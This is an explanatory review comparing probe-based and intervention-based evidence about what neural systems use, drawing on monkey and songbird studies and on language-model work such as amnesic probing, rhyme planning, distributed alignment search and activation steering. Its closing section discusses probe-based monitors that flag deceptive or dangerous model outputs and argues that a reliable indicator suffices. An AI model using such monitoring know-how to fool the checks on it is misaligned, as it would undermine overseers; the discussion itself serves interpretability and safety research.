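Area LIP, in the parietal lobe, had looked like a place where the brain forms the decision. As a monkey watches the dots, the firing rate of many LIP neurons steadily rises or falls, and it changes faster when more dots move in the same direction, much as a running total of the evidence would.

Katz, Yates and colleagues compared the two areas in a similar task (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016). They first measured each neuron's choice probability, the AUROC for predicting the monkey's choice from that neuron's firing when the stimulus is the same. Choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone choosing where to intervene from these figures would have chosen LIP.

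They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that firing had stopped. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The drug was working in LIP, because in a separate task that let the monkeys look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

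The MT result is the more secure of the two, because a large, specific loss shows that the task depended on the silenced neurons, while the absence of a loss could mean that other areas took over. Katz and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of recovery within or across sessions. They also ran six sessions with both choice targets on the affected side, to limit help from the other half of the brain, and again saw no clear change. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, a later study of four monkeys, reports that silencing LIP does impair decisions and that the brain compensates on two time scales. There is some reason to expect this from MT, since the monkey with the small lesion described above returned to its old thresholds within a week.

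The placement of the stimulus may matter too. In their 2016 experiment, Katz and colleagues put one of the choice targets, but not the moving dots, in the part of the visual field covered by the silenced LIP neurons. They mention the opposite arrangement as an open question. According to Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, another group has since found that silencing LIP impairs decisions about visual patterns, and thinks that the 2016 experiment tested only LIP's role in planning movements. The 2016 result therefore doesn't show that LIP plays no part in decisions. It does show that choice probability and silencing ranked the two areas in opposite orders, at least in this task.

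A brain area can track a choice without causing it if, for example, other areas send it signals about the decision. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to test for this. The experimenters measured choice probability in the electrical field around their electrodes in visual areas MT and V4, before and after silencing the local neurons. Any part of the signal that remains after the local neurons stop firing must come from elsewhere.

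### Amnesic probing

Language-model researchers can erase one kind of information and leave the rest, which is more selective than silencing a region. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a 2018 model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

Their procedure begins with a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. They project the probe's directions out of the activations, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a new probe's accuracy is at most one percentage point higher than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the edited activations.

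Deleting anything from an activation can lower a model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If accuracy falls as much as it does after the erasure, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. To check whether the erasure also removed other information, they gave the true labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels was enough to explain the damage.

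Before any edit, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, since each word was visible in the input. The table gives the results for six properties at the last layer, in per cent except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
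| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but not needed. A probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than chance, yet erasing the information does no harm. Erasing part of speech does much more damage than removing random directions, and the errors also match what was erased. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and erased coarse part of speech, BERT began to put content words where grammatical ones belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". The random control greatly weakens the evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Erasing them took out 738 directions,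 and BERT's activations have only 768 values, so removing that many leaves very little, whichever directions they are.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, which has become the study's best-known finding. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word accuracy is about −0.09, but it covers only six properties, and with six points even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy in the table mainly because 86% of the words share one label. If we instead rank the probes by how far they beat always guessing the most common label, the correlation becomes 0.77. Elazar and colleagues themselves decline to rank the properties by importance, because erasing each one took a different number of directions. The phrase-boundary result is better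 evidence for their conclusion than the correlation is.

Even that result applies only to the last layer. When they erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, with the target words hidden, layers 5 to 7 mattered somewhat, so BERT may use the information early and merely carry it along afterwards. Later layers can also restore most of what an erasure hides from linear probes. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

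Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, found a looser version of the same mismatch in image-recognition networks, with only a weak relation between the units that probes pick out and the units whose removal harms performance. They predicted the harm better when they also considered each unit's average activity. They suspect that probes work as well as they do because the two sets of units partly overlap.

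### Planning a rhyme

A model can hold the same information at several tokens but read it from only one of them. Rhyming couplets make a good test because a model that ends the first line with "fright" has to end the second with a word like "night". In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text models keep the information that determines the second rhyme.

They trained probes on the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, to predict the word that would end it, on average eight tokens later. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead does no better than a table of word frequencies. In couplets it did much better, and in the largest model of each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) the probe at the line break also clearly beat a probe at the next token. A reader could reasonably conclude that these models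 plan the rhyme at the line break.

Ma and Rui then patched the activations. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the activation at the line break in the "fright" run with the one from the "fear" run. If the model relies on that activation to choose the rhyme, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". They did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched all layers at once.

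| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break. The success at the last word shows that patching can redirect the rhyme in the other models too. Patching in an activation from an unrelated sentence, or one made of zeros, almost never produced the new rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

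The zeros in the table could also mean that the model uses both the line break and the original last word, but follows the word when the two conflict. The word is still available when only the line break changes, so strictly the result shows only that the line break cannot override it. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy information about the rhyme to the line break, where no later computation uses it.

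In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word redirects the rhyme up to about layer 30, while patching the line break does not. After that, the last word rapidly loses its effect and the line break gains one. At layer 33, patching the line break alone switches the rhyme 63% of the time. If patching the last word no longer changes the rhyme, the model must already have copied the information that determines the rhyme somewhere else.

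Ma and Rui traced most of the copying to five attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. When they patched only the information that those five heads carry from the last word to the line break, the rhyme switched 57% of the time.

All these patching results come from five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions each, and the 95% interval around the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. But steering, with directions averaged over 1,000 prompts, gave similar results in the three largest models. A separate study, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), also found that Qwen3 models do little planning when they complete couplets. It cites an earlier result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and helped shape the line leading up to it. Some models therefore do plan this way, but the probes at the line break did not show which ones.

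### Why the readable direction need not be the influential one

A probe can also identify the wrong direction within a single activation, as it did in the model with two values, a and b. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) propose measuring this error as the angle between the directions a probe reads and the directions that affect the output. They call it the readout-mediator angle.

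Their argument starts from what each direction depends on. Let x be the activation with its average subtracted, and z the property. The best linear probe uses the direction u for which the score u·x correlates most strongly with z, and the solution, up to scaling, is

u = Σ⁻¹c

where c lists the covariance of each activation value with z, and Σ holds the covariances of the activation values with one another. Everything in this formula comes from the data, and the later layers of the model do not appear in it.

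Now suppose that we remove direction u and ask how much the output changes. Let g be the gradient of the output, which lists how fast the output changes as each activation value changes. To a first approximation,

change in output = (u·x)(u·g)

If the activations vary equally in every direction, removing the direction along which the gradients are largest changes the output most, on average. (Formally, this direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ.) The gradients depend on the later layers. In the two-value model, the probe direction is (1, 8), but the output changes only with a, so the influential direction is (1, 0), about 83 degrees from the probe direction.

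The two directions coincide only if the data and the later layers happen to align, and Fadnavis and colleagues see no reason why they should in a deep network. This argument convincingly shows that the directions can differ, but not that they will be nearly perpendicular. It also understates how related the directions are. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the factor u·x makes the influential direction depend on the data as well.

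### How large an angle to expect by chance

Random directions in a residual stream are nearly perpendicular. We therefore need to know what angle chance would produce before we treat an angle near 90 degrees as strong evidence that a probe reads the wrong direction.

Take a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. The squares of its d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. A fixed subspace of k dimensions contains k of those components, if we choose the axes to suit, so the squared length of the part inside it averages k/d. That squared length is also the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and the subspace. A typical angle is therefore

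arccos √(k/d)

Activations in Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, have 2,304 values. For a two-dimensional subspace, √(2/2304) is 0.0295 and the angle is 88.3 degrees. For a four-dimensional subspace, √(4/2304) is 1/24 and the angle is 87.6 degrees.

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k angles between them, one for each pair of best-matched directions. The readout-mediator angle is the average of these angles. The formula slightly underestimates that average. Fadnavis and colleagues measured a mean of 88.0 degrees in a sample of 100 random four-dimensional subspaces.

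### Removing the date directions from Gemma 2 2B

In the main task, Gemma 2 2B has to calculate the number of days between two dates, such as 15 March and 22 June, and it gets 42% of the answers right. The probe predicts the sine and cosine of each date's angle on a circle representing the year, so that 31 December and 1 January are neighbours. At layer 1, which Fadnavis and colleagues chose because the probe did well there, its R-squared on held-out prompts is 0.981, meaning that it accounts for 98.1% of the variation in a date's position on the circle.

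They compared the probe's subspace with one found by a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a small subspace so that intervening on it changes the output in a chosen way. Here, the chosen change was damage. Over 400 training steps, they adjusted the subspace so that removing it would make the correct answer as unlikely as possible. (The main text describes the training as minimising the model's error, but the losses it reached are negative, which makes sense only if it maximised the error.)

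Removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as little as removing random directions did. Removing a two-dimensional DAS subspace cut accuracy from 42% to 4%, and removing a four-dimensional one cut it to 0%. The angle between the probe and DAS subspaces was 88.3 degrees in two dimensions and 87.9 degrees in four, as expected by chance.

Two other tasks gave similar results. For single-digit addition, where the probe was perfectly accurate, removing its subspace did not reduce accuracy, while removing a DAS subspace cut accuracy from 100% to 32% on 25 prompts. On a task about positions along a number line, removing the probe's subspace raised accuracy by 6 points, while removing the DAS subspace cut it from 20% to zero. In three further models, of up to 9 billion parameters, DAS removal cut accuracy on the date task from 44–51% to 6% or less, but the comparison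 there was with removing random directions, not the probe's subspace.

Fadnavis and colleagues also suggest how the model works out durations. They found attention heads that favour pairs of dates 30 or 61 days apart, roughly one or two months, and removing the top ten together lowered the score by 17.2 points. MLPs in the last third of the network then seem to turn calendar positions into lengths of time. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature closest to the probe's subspace responds to the names of months. It had no measurable effect on duration answers, but amplifying it made the model list months. The probe therefore found something that can affect the output, though apparently not in this task.

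### What the date experiment establishes

Fadnavis and colleagues summarize their results by saying that probes "decode what is present; DAS recovers what is used". Both halves need qualifying.

The model must use the dates, because it could not get 42% of the durations right without them. The failed removal shows, at most, that the model doesn't need the particular directions the probe found, because the dates may still be readable along others. The method description also places the edit at the position just before the answer, in which case later attention heads could still have read each date from the tokens where it appears. In a stricter test, Fadnavis and colleagues removed four directions chosen by LEACE, the erasure method, and accuracy rose by a point. This result makes it less likely that copies along other directions at the same token explain the failed removal, but it has no bearing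 on copies at other tokens.

DAS was used to search for the most damaging subspace, so it would find damage if any subspace could cause it. Random directions are a weak comparison because they weren't trained to cause damage. Removing the DAS subspace also changed the activation much more, taking away 19% of its length, compared with 3% for the probe's four directions and 4% for random ones.

The way the model failed is also suspicious. After the removal, its answers no longer began with a number. A model that had lost only the date information should still guess a number, and would sometimes be right. At layer 1, the SAE features closest to the DAS subspace respond to forms of "to be", as in "the number of days is", and weakly promote number tokens. The subspace may carry a cue that a number should come next, which the model needs to answer correctly but which isn't a calculation with dates.

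Some of the controls are evidence against that reading. With the same subspace removed, the model still answered 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions perfectly, so it could still produce numbers. The removal also reduced accuracy on 100 date questions that Fadnavis and colleagues had kept out of the training. The effect was weaker when the wording changed. On questions that asked for an explicit comparison of dates, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%, rather than to zero. The subspace seems to matter specifically for questions about durations, but part of what it holds may be specific to the original questions' wording.

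Layer 1 is an odd place to look for the calculation in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, gave its highest score at layer 24 (1.90) and one of its lowest at layer 1 (0.14). Fadnavis and colleagues reply that early damage spreads to everything later, but that is true of damage to any early ingredient of the answer. They also report that the probe and DAS subspaces are nearly perpendicular at every layer, but they compared probes from all 26 layers with the DAS subspace from layer 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a probe at layer 24 would line up with the directions that matter at layer 24.

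A direction's angle to the DAS subspace is a poor guide to its influence. The four directions in which the activations vary most lie at 86.7 degrees to that subspace, within about a degree of the angle expected by chance, yet removing them caused a drop of 18.5 points. The theorem that links a large angle to a small effect assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, but at layer 1 about a dozen directions hold most of the variation. A direction that carries much of the activation can have a large effect even if it tilts only slightly towards the DAS subspace. The evidence that the probe's directions don't matter therefore comes from removing them, and the angle adds little.

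The study's most straightforward evidence against inferring use from a good probe required neither DAS nor any other intervention. Fadnavis and colleagues also trained date probes on Pythia 1.4B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Before the first training step, when the weights were still random, the probe's R-squared was 0.956, and by the end of training it had risen only to 0.998. A network with random weights has learned nothing about calendars, but different dates contain different tokens, and a probe can tell the tokens apart.

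## The view that interventions can mislead as well

After the DAS removal in the date experiment, Gemma 2 2B no longer began its answers with a number, so the damage may have had little to do with dates. Interventions can mislead in two ways. A behaviour can change even though the model doesn't normally use the information researchers meant to alter, and it can stay the same even though the model does use it. Much of the evidence for this comes from researchers who rely on interventions themselves.

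### Removing too much or too little

If a model performs worse after researchers delete a concept, they can attribute the decline to the loss of that concept only if the deletion removed nothing else the model needs. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by measuring the completeness and selectivity of interventions. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties unchanged.

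Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The correct verb is "locks" rather than "lock" because "boy" is singular. The grammatical number of "keys" doesn't affect the verb, so editing how BERT represents the number of "boy" should not change how it represents the number of "keys". To check this, they trained separate validation probes for the two properties on sentences in which the properties varied independently, then applied these probes to the edited activations.

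When the edit swaps singular for plural, completeness is the probability the validation probe gives the new value. When the edit is meant to delete the property, completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probe's probability for "singular", so a perfect deletion, which leaves the probe at 50:50, scores 1. Selectivity starts at 1 and falls as the probe for the other noun changes its prediction. The table shows four methods at BERT's last layer, each at the strength that best balanced the two measures.

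| Method | What it does to the activation | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes it to the other side of several linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Alters it slightly to change a nonlinear probe's prediction | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Projects out one linear probe's direction after another | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace that carries the linear information | 0.30 | 0.78 |

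FGSM can falsely suggest that a model uses a concept. It changes the encoded grammatical number of "boy" fairly thoroughly, but it also disturbs what the activation encodes about "keys", and either change could affect the verb. FGSM and two similar methods damaged BERT's verb choices most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were much less selective. Researchers who tune an intervention for the largest effect on behaviour may therefore choose a setting that disturbs information they didn't mean to change.

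INLP is the iterative procedure that Elazar and colleagues used for amnesic probing. Its completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two answers an average probability of about 83%. If a model behaves the same after such a removal, the information may have survived. Canby and colleagues suspect that part of the low score is an artefact, because no English sentence has a subject without a number and the validation probes were not trained on activations like the edited ones. The check is also somewhat circular, because a validation probe measures what a probe can decode after the edit, which may differ from what BERT's later layers use.

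### Activations that never occur naturally

An edit can also create a combination of values that the model never produces by itself, and nobody knows in advance how the later layers will respond. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

A network takes four values, h₁ to h₄, and sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three hidden units and outputs A if any of them is active. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive. Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit's sum is zero or less for all four, so it is always inactive.

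To steer from B to A, we add the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's sum becomes 0.5. The network then outputs A, but only because of this third unit, which no natural input activates. The steering produces A without showing how the network normally reaches that answer.

Grant and colleagues add that the answer A disappears if they move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of the two class A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). That check is weaker than it looks, because the network doesn't classify even the exact average of two class A inputs as A. The silent third unit is enough to support their argument without this check.

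In real models, Grant and colleagues found that steering with average differences, rebuilding activations from SAE features, and a form of DAS all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the direction of the shift. But it can also do harm that an experiment misses. In an extended version of the small network, the same edit gives the answer A until a separate context value passes 0.75, and then gives a third answer, C. Without the edit, C would need a context value of 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would not see this error.

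Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to penalise DAS during training when a patched activation differs from natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. They caution that this reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

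### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction can mislead even though, unlike steering, it uses values from a real run. It mixes two runs, which can produce unnatural activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that affects it but normally doesn't vary.

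Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5.

| What we patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
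|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch raises the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1, its value in one run, to 5, its value in the other, by adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The addition to h₁ has no effect, but the addition to h₂ is doubled on its way to the output, which rises from 1 to 5. Judged by the output alone, this patch works as well as the one on h₃, even though neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output in a normal run.

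Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which can identify Mary as the recipient when Mary and John go shopping and John then gives someone milk. They used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes which name came first. A direction in the MLP at layer 8 seemed to work, since patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But patching the entire MLP activation at that layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, the 46.7% fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. It still removed 127.5% after the same trimming.

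In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They apply the trimming test to h₃ in the copying network, the one value everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

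This objection depends on leaving the trimmed direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, but in this network rescaling removes the discrepancy, and the output is 5. The output is also 5 for the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0), because the output weights of a network with one output respond to only one direction. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions here. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where rotating the hidden values would swap the two directions' roles.

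The dispute is therefore about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer only 4% of the time, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components share this task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely flips the answer. The comparison with patching the whole MLP seems more informative than either argument. If patching one direction shifts the preference a lot, but patching the whole MLP doesn't shift it the same way, then either the rest of the activation normally cancels that direction's effect or the patch has created an effect that the model doesn't normally have. In both cases, the result of patching one direction is a poor description of what the MLP contributes.

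### Steering towards a letter

Steering can also change a model's answer in the intended way for the wrong reason. Researchers often test steering on multiple-choice questions, where the model picks a letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the steering direction in these tests represents the concept or the letter.

They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built their directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed what the letters stood for but kept the same directions. A direction that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C.

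With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the push towards the old letter was 3.00, while the push towards the intended meaning was −0.33. Averaged over four models, the push towards the old letter was larger under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues then replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the rows. The effect followed each label's place in its sequence, so a direction that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3, wherever it appeared on the page.

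The effect appeared mainly at later layers. A component chosen because it changes the model's preference among the letters kept 96.3% of the effect with 15.4% of the direction's squared length. But on a different set of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, and one model departed from the overall pattern on a test of logical inference. A good multiple-choice score under one lettering therefore doesn't show that steering acts on the concept, but we can't assume that it acts on the letters either.

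### What silencing a songbird's brain area shows about its role

Interventions in neuroscience can also give a false sign of use. Songbirds were known to sing their learned song after losing a brain area called Nif, and rats were known to perform certain learned movements after losing motor cortex. Yet *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that temporarily silencing these areas severely impaired both skills. Permanent lesions also impaired them immediately, but both skills then recovered fully without treatment.

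The likely explanation is that HVC, a downstream area that controls song, can't work properly when signals from Nif stop suddenly, until its activity settles again. An area can therefore be necessary at a given moment because it keeps another area in its working range, even if it holds none of the information needed for the behaviour. Newsome and colleagues had to rule out a similar possibility for MT.

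Ablation in a language model is always sudden, because later layers receive the altered activation within the same run and have no time to adapt. Retraining the model after the removal would be the closest counterpart to recovery from a lesion, but the retrained model might learn a new way to do the task. The same doubt applies to brains. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds in which experimenters permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in the brain region HVC. The birds' song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, although some HVC activity remained abnormal. A brain that recovers can manage without the lost part, but it may still have used that part before the damage.

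The result can also depend on the method of interference. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, brief pulses of light aimed at the Nif fibres in HVC left the song intact in four birds, although such light changed HVC's activity under anaesthesia. Reardon (2015) interviewed the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth for *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Deisseroth was not surprised that temporary and permanent interference have different effects, and thinks that any one manipulation may give only partial information.

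### When other components make up for a removal

A part's role can go undetected when another part can take over its job. Two areas of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that the animal needs neither area to make these movements.

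Language models can compensate for a removed component within a single run. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads and measured the change in the correct next token's logit, the number the model converts into a probability. If a head adds 0.5 directly to this logit, removing the head would, without compensation, lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, changes in later components have restored the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair, and they found it on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families.

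Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the contributions of the remaining components. For example, if a logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream by about 2%, then the remaining 14.5 is multiplied by 1.02 to give 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, and cancel less when a head is missing.

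The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. No fixed correction can therefore recover the head's contribution from the measured drop. In the example, the head supplied 0.5 in the normal run, whereas ablation measures the change in the prediction after the repair.

### Steering that changes nothing

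Failed steering is even harder to interpret than failed removal, because the direction, layer, token and strength all have to be right. In the two-value model, shifting activations by an ordinary amount along the probe direction had little effect, even though the model used the concept.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked in Gemma 3 4B for the realization effect, the tendency of human gamblers to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper and fewer once the loss has been settled. They computed a direction at layer 18 by taking the difference between the model's average activations for settled and paper outcomes across 756 pairs of prompts. The direction distinguished the two on new prompts, including some written by another model. Walsh and Barkett then steered Gemma along this direction while it chose wagers of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.

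The median change in the wager was zero at every dose from −50 to +150. The average rose by 7 francs at +50 and by 12 at −50, although opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Wagers also did not differ noticeably more between pairs of prompts that naturally differed more along the direction (r = 0.07).

The controls don't fully support the conclusion that Gemma represents whether a loss is settled but ignores it when choosing a wager. Walsh and Barkett also steered Gemma while it classified each situation as settled or on paper, a task the direction ought to affect if it affects anything. The share that Gemma called settled rose only from 14% to 20%, and its accuracy stayed near chance. Gemma also didn't clearly show the human realization effect, so there was little established behaviour for the direction to control. The result is good evidence that Gemma's wagers don't depend on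 this direction at this layer, but much weaker evidence that Gemma doesn't use the information.

In one medical study, steering failed to correct a model's errors and a removal did harm. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied "overthinking" errors, in which Llama-3.1-8B answers an exam question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but reasons its way to a wrong answer in another. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried to correct them with 29 forms of steering, varying the direction, layer and strength, but none reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions.

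Removing the overthinking direction had an effect on the answers that did not appear with steering. Projecting it out at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu offers two explanations. The model may need this direction for correct reasoning, or the direction may overlap with others that it needs. The overlap is large, because 88% of the overthinking direction lies along a general direction that separates wrong answers from right ones. The drop in accuracy is therefore not necessarily an effect of overthinking. The evidence is also modest, since a variant that adjusted for the spread of the activations lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which could be chance.

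Timing may explain part of the failure. Before the model began its answer, a probe for overthinking was right 54.4% of the time, close to chance. The 71.6% comes from the last token of the finished answer. A direction taken from that token describes how the reasoning turned out, and it may not represent the same thing when added while the model is still reasoning. The strength of the intervention also mattered. Adding one direction raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points, and a stronger push along it lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. When Liu trained a small nonlinear network to edit the activations, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so editing activations can correct at least some of the errors.

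### How interventionists reply

Researchers found nearly all of these faults by intervening again in a different way. Otchy and colleagues compared silencing with lesions, Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP as well as one direction, and Gao and colleagues changed the letters. Researchers who favor interventions can reasonably argue that a misleading intervention should be corrected with a better set of interventions, and that returning to probes would solve none of the problems.

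The usual safeguard for interventions is a comparison with random directions, which is why Liu's 3.6 points deserve some weight. But this comparison misses some faults. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random directions from their figures, and steering still followed the letters. A random direction is also unlikely to activate a particular dormant pathway, so the comparison would probably miss that fault too. Detecting these faults requires a comparison that varies the suspected cause itself.

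Dose curves provide a different check. If a direction controls a behaviour, a larger push should usually have a larger effect until the model breaks down, and a push the other way should reverse the effect. Walsh and Barkett's wagers showed neither pattern. Researchers also need to check that the output still makes sense. The task required exactly two whole numbers, but 222 of Gemma's 648 responses at a dose of −50 did not meet this requirement, so Walsh and Barkett repeated their analysis on the responses that did. In the medical study, steering changed 38–56% of the answers and shifted them towards one option. It corrected almost nothing overall, so counting only changed answers would have made it look successful.

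An intervention result is less likely to be an accident when adding and removing a direction agree. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested both on Qwen3-4B as it moved through a text maze. Messages in the maze announced that a wind would soon carry the model to a rewarding or a punishing square, and they found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Steering along it by a natural amount changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while none of eight random directions changed more than 1%. That result alone suggests that the model uses the direction, but removing it hardly reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303 on their measure.

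Li and colleagues then trained the model on the maze with rewards and repeated the removal, this time at three layers. Before training, removal had reduced the effect of the announcements by about 2%, which could have been chance. Afterwards it reduced the effect by 19%, significantly more than removing matched random directions did. The direction could already influence the model's moves before training, but the model's ordinary response to the announcements measurably depended on it only after training.

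## The view that a monitor needs a reliable indicator, not a cause

Showing that a model uses a direction can take several experiments, and their results may still conflict. Someone who runs a monitor can reasonably question whether they need to show this. A monitor has to flag deceptive or dangerous outputs, and a probe that flags them reliably does that job whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. If an ablation later shows that the model ignores that direction, the probe still catches as many cases as before.

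Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by testing the blood for troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle. The test is a useful indicator even though the leaked protein doesn't cause the attack and removing it wouldn't help the patient.

### Functional and predictive inference

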